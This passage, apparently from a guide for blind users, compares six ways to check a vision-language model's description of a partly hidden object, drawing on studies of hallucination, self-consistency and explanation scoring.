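When a claim falls short of the bar, the user can try to find out what it rests on or get better evidence. Each of these checks misses a different kind of mistake:

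| Check | In the workshop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate "seen" from "inferred" | Ask which items are visible and which are guesses | A guess that the model labels as seen |
| Describe before naming | Ask for the strip's colour, shape and markings first | A description already slanted towards one object |
| Repeat the question | Ask five times and compare | A mistake that every run shares |
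| Mask the region | Cover the strip and ask again | A strip that the model uses but misreads |
| Mark unsupported words | Run a detector over the description | A likely guess |
| Take another photograph | Step to one side | Anything still out of view |

**Separating "seen" from "inferred".** Asking for visible evidence seems to help. In the construction test by Orooje and colleagues, such a prompt raised GPT-4V's precision from 45% to 61%. But the same model that made the guess also labels it "seen" or "inferred".

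Readers can misuse the labels too. When participants in Chen and colleagues' study had only one description, they flagged 24 claims, 5 of them because the wording was tentative. One participant thought a description was very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. Readers may therefore trust a careless description that has no labels more than a careful one that has them.

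**Describing before naming.** He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people in much the same position as a remote reviewer. Online participants got a question about a picture, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and had to judge whether the answer was right. The researchers gave each explanation two scores:

1. Visual fidelity is the share of the details in the explanation that another model, GPT-4o, confirms are in the picture.
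2. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. Software hides the answer's name, estimates how strongly the explanation implies each option, and divides the chosen option's figure by the total.

In one example, a VLM said a photograph taken in the afternoon showed noon, citing the light and a clock on a building. The explanation's fidelity score was 0.50. Its contrastiveness score was only 0.57 because it implied noon with a probability of 0.98 but also implied afternoon with a probability of 0.72. When participants saw the product of the two scores, their judgements were 11.1 percentage points more accurate, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often.

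An explanation that the object is "red, rounded and upright" would have perfect fidelity for the strip in the workshop. But it would fit a gas cylinder equally well, so with two candidates its contrastiveness would be about 0.5. A user can get some of the benefit of a contrastiveness check by asking what else would look like this.

The scores are less dependable on photographs taken by blind people, where the combined score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones for only one of the three VLMs. He et al. attribute this mainly to answer keys that rejected valid answers. Contrastiveness also depends on the list of alternatives, so if the list omits a gas cylinder, the explanation will look better than it is. The VLMs also mostly answered first and explained afterwards, which makes it easy to produce an explanation that fits the name already given. Asking for the description first should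 reduce that problem, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

Asking a model the same question several times averages out the randomness in how it picks words. It can't remove a mistake that comes from the picture, the question or the model's training, because those are the same each time.

Suppose each run has a 75% chance of answering "fire extinguisher". The majority of five runs will give that answer 90% of the time, but the chance that the object is an extinguisher is still 75%. At the site where gas cylinders are as common as extinguishers, a model that still used the workshop's prior would produce the same majority, but the chance of an extinguisher would be only 25%.

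*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of language models, calls the extreme case a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that a model repeats, in substance, in all 15 additional samples. Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

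Asking a different model is better than asking the same one again, because it may make different mistakes. But several models may agree that a partly hidden object is a fire extinguisher only because they have all learned that workshops usually contain them.

**Masking the region.** If the model gives the same answer with the strip covered, the room or the question was probably enough to produce it, though the answer may still be right. Comparing only the names can hide the strip's effect. In the workshop example, the strip lowers the chance of an extinguisher from 90% to 75%, but "extinguisher" is still the most likely answer. It is better to compare probabilities, or to ask for a ranked list of candidates, with and without the mask.

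If masking a region changes the answer, the region mattered, but the model may still have misread it. The mask also hides part of the image, so the model may guess what is behind it. A blind user can't easily mark the right area without help from software.

**Marking unsupported words.** Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, trained a small detector to mark the false words in a description. For most of their 155,953 examples, they had GPT-4 insert a false detail into a correct text, so they knew which words to mark. In captions, the detector had a precision of 72% and a recall of 71%, compared with 12% and 30% when using a VLM's own word probabilities. An average caption had 58 words, 2.7 of them false. At those rates, the detector would find about 1.9 of the false words and wrongly mark about 0.8 others.

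The detector scored higher on short answers, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 100%. Marking every word as false would have scored equally well, because about 91% of the words in that set were false.

The detector may not examine the picture closely. When Park and colleagues blurred objects that the text described correctly, the average probability of hallucination that the detector assigned rose only from 19.7% to 20.8%, even with heavy blur. A detector that depended on seeing the object should probably have reacted much more, though they present the small rise as a sensible, gradual response to uncertainty.

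The training examples also mark words that are false, rather than words that the image doesn't support. If the object behind the door frame is a fire extinguisher, "fire extinguisher" counts as correct, even though the visible strip isn't enough to identify it.

**Taking another photograph** is the only one of the six checks that can add evidence about the hidden part of the scene. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a well-chosen second view roughly doubled the share of size comparisons that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right. Blind people already do this. When the app in the household-products study answered "Don't know", participants turned the object to show another side more than half the time.

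Taking another photograph is harder when the photographer can't tell what the camera recorded. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* complained that one app announced which edges of a document were in view, but not which way to move the phone or how far. They preferred the directions that remote human assistants give, such as "more to the left". A VLM could give similar help by reporting that the door frame hides most of the object and suggesting a step to one side. The new photograph might still show that the cylinder is an extinguisher without showing its gauge. Someone would then have to photograph the gauge or read it in person to find out whether the extinguisher is charged.
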